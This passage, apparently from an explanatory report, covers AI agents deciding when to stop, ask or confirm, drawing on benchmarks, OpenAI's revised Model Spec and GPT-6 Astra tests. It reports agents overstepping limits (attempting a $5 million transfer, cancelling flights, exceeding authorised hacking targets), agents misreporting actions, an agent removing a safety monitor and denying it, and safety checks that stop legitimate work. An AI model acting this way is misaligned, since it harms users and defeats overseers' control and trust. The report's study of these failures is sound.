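The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models correctly went ahead 80.6% of the time but correctly stopped only 59.1%. Only Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than at going ahead. The table averages the 17 models' published scores for each reason to stop.

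| Reason to stop | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| The available tools can't do the job | 67% |
| An essential tool fails | 56% |
| A risk appears during the work | 55% |
| The request lacks a necessary detail | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% |
| The instructions contradict one another | 33% |
| The evidence is contradictory | 28% |

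Models were better at recognising when they couldn't do something than when they shouldn't do it yet. "Finalize the report" would belong in the fifth row, where the best model passed 53.3% of the pairs. An agent asked to finalize a report usually has both a save command and a send command, and either will work, so no error message prompts it to reconsider.

Some outcomes were safe only by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Checking the final balance would not have revealed these attempts, which is a reason to examine what agents tried to do as well as what they changed.

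Agents also noticed problems too late. When a user asked them to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled it before pointing out the contradiction. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, agents had already seen that reason in a tool's output. This resembles the earlier finding that models can recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have stopped, they took the action and then told the user they hadn't. In another 17.8%, they did no harm but never told the user that anything was wrong, so the user might have assumed the job was done.

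Liu and colleagues found that models were about as likely to stop correctly when a task would change something (58.5%) as when it only called for a report (61.8%), which fits Ji and colleagues' result on blast radius. Better general ability didn't reliably make models better at stopping. Newer Claude models had improved at stopping by 13 percentage points and newer Gemini models by 22, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at stopping.

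An automated process generated all of these tasks, although three people who checked 100 pairs each judged at least 94% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task once. The scoring treats a flat refusal and a good question as equally correct, so a high score doesn't mean an agent would be pleasant to work with. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### What developers tell their models to do

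Developers publish documents that describe how their models should read requests, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions and values, not just their specific instructions. The new version has five values, and according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI considers the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation.

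Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the spec's new and old texts. Under the spec, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the request is ambiguous, it should try to satisfy all the likely readings. It should check with users who might regret a request on reflection, ask for clarification when needed, or offer a safer alternative. It must not get around a prohibition by having another agent do what is forbidden.

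A model told to look past the wording of a request may overrule the user. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In its example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but its prediction of that regret doesn't count as the user's decision. This is consistent with OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which says the company wants models to follow instructions in an agreed order of authority instead of judging for themselves which ones are good for society.

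The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) used the request "clean up my desktop" as an example of a misunderstanding, in which the agent deletes all the files. The literal wording arguably allows that, but the user's goal is probably to make files easier to find, and the unstated standard is that nothing important is lost. Under that version, models were supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. Sorting files into folders depends little on such assumptions because the user can move them back, while deleting them assumes that nobody needs them. Under the 2026 rules as Mowshowitz describes them, an agent might move the clutter into one folder, tell the user, and ask whether to delete it.

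Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the latest revision widened the difference. With the cluttered desktop, the two approaches would presumably lead to the same result. OpenAI's model would follow a rule about actions that rest on assumptions, and Claude would do what a considerate person would do with somebody else's files. The approaches seem more likely to produce different results in cases that no rule anticipates, where a model with only rules has less guidance and one that relies on judgement is harder to predict.

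OpenAI used to put its rule about controlling and reporting side effects at the highest level of authority but now lets users override it, which could matter for unstated limits. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Mowshowitz's stronger criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. "Clean up my desktop" has this weakness too, since hardly anyone would defend deleting everything. A folder of drafts that the user hasn't opened for two years would be a better test.

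### Whether models follow these rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, Constantin reports. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec, but those tests predate the revision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models caused unwanted outcomes in computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran the test on Claude models and found rates of 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. All the models ran in a generic harness without the protections that OpenAI's products normally have.

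A ninefold drop between successive models is large enough to suggest a real improvement. The comparison with Claude is less reliable, because OpenAI designed the test and chose the tasks, and its own model's training may have resembled the test. The comparison does not include Claude Fable 5.2, which was released later.

A second test gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether they went beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a third test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action, even when evading the reviewer was easy and the task was otherwise impossible. Both results show restraint under pressure, but an authorised target and a refusal are fairly explicit limits, so these results are weaker evidence about whether Astra would see that "finalize" might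 not mean "send".

OpenAI describes how Astra handles ambiguous requests but doesn't give a score. Astra is meant to fill routine gaps from context and ask when an answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user never answers, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions but waits before any consequential decision. This is close to the policy supported by the calculation at the start of the section, provided that the model can identify consequential decisions. Ji and colleagues' agents mostly couldn't identify them or didn't act on the distinction, and nobody has published a comparable test of Astra.

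### Confirmation before irreversible actions

A harness can require the user's approval before certain actions, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the model's judgement. This works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to drop confirmations. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode with fewer prompts. Most of the proposed actions may have been fine, so the 93% doesn't prove that people approve without reading, but it does mean that users get used to saying yes.

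A simple formula shows why that habit matters:

gain from a confirmation = chance the action is wrong × chance the user catches it × harm avoided − cost of interrupting

Suppose emailing the bank has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the mistake would do 1,000 points of harm, and each interruption to ask the manager for approval does 1 point. If the manager catches half of the mistakes, asking prevents an average of 5 points of harm and is worth the interruption. If renaming a file is just as likely to be a mistake, but a mistake would do only 20 points of harm, asking prevents an average of 0.1 points and isn't worth it. Now suppose the agent asks for approval of every renamed file, and the manager gets so used to clicking "yes" that they catch only one mistake in twenty. Asking about the bank email then prevents an average of only 0.5 points of harm, so the unnecessary prompts have made a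 useful one no longer worth the interruption.

Software can do the first check instead. Switching on OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut the rate of unwanted outcomes in the computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. But OpenAI warns that its additional safety checks on Astra sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but the task stops if software is calling the model directly.

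Ji and colleagues would let agents work freely where a mistake affects only one contained object, and keep a person involved for live traffic, deployment and capacity. They also suggest having the operating system block the most destructive commands, so that protection doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The easiest measure they suggest is for the user to name the exact thing to be changed.

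An agent can take some precautions without using any of the user's time, such as checking that a replacement flight exists before it cancels the original, or saving the email to the bank as a draft. When it does have to interrupt, its question should include the details that could be wrong. "Send the January–March report, including salaries, to the bank now?" lets the manager check the period, the salaries and the recipient, while "Allow this email?" is easy to approve without thinking.
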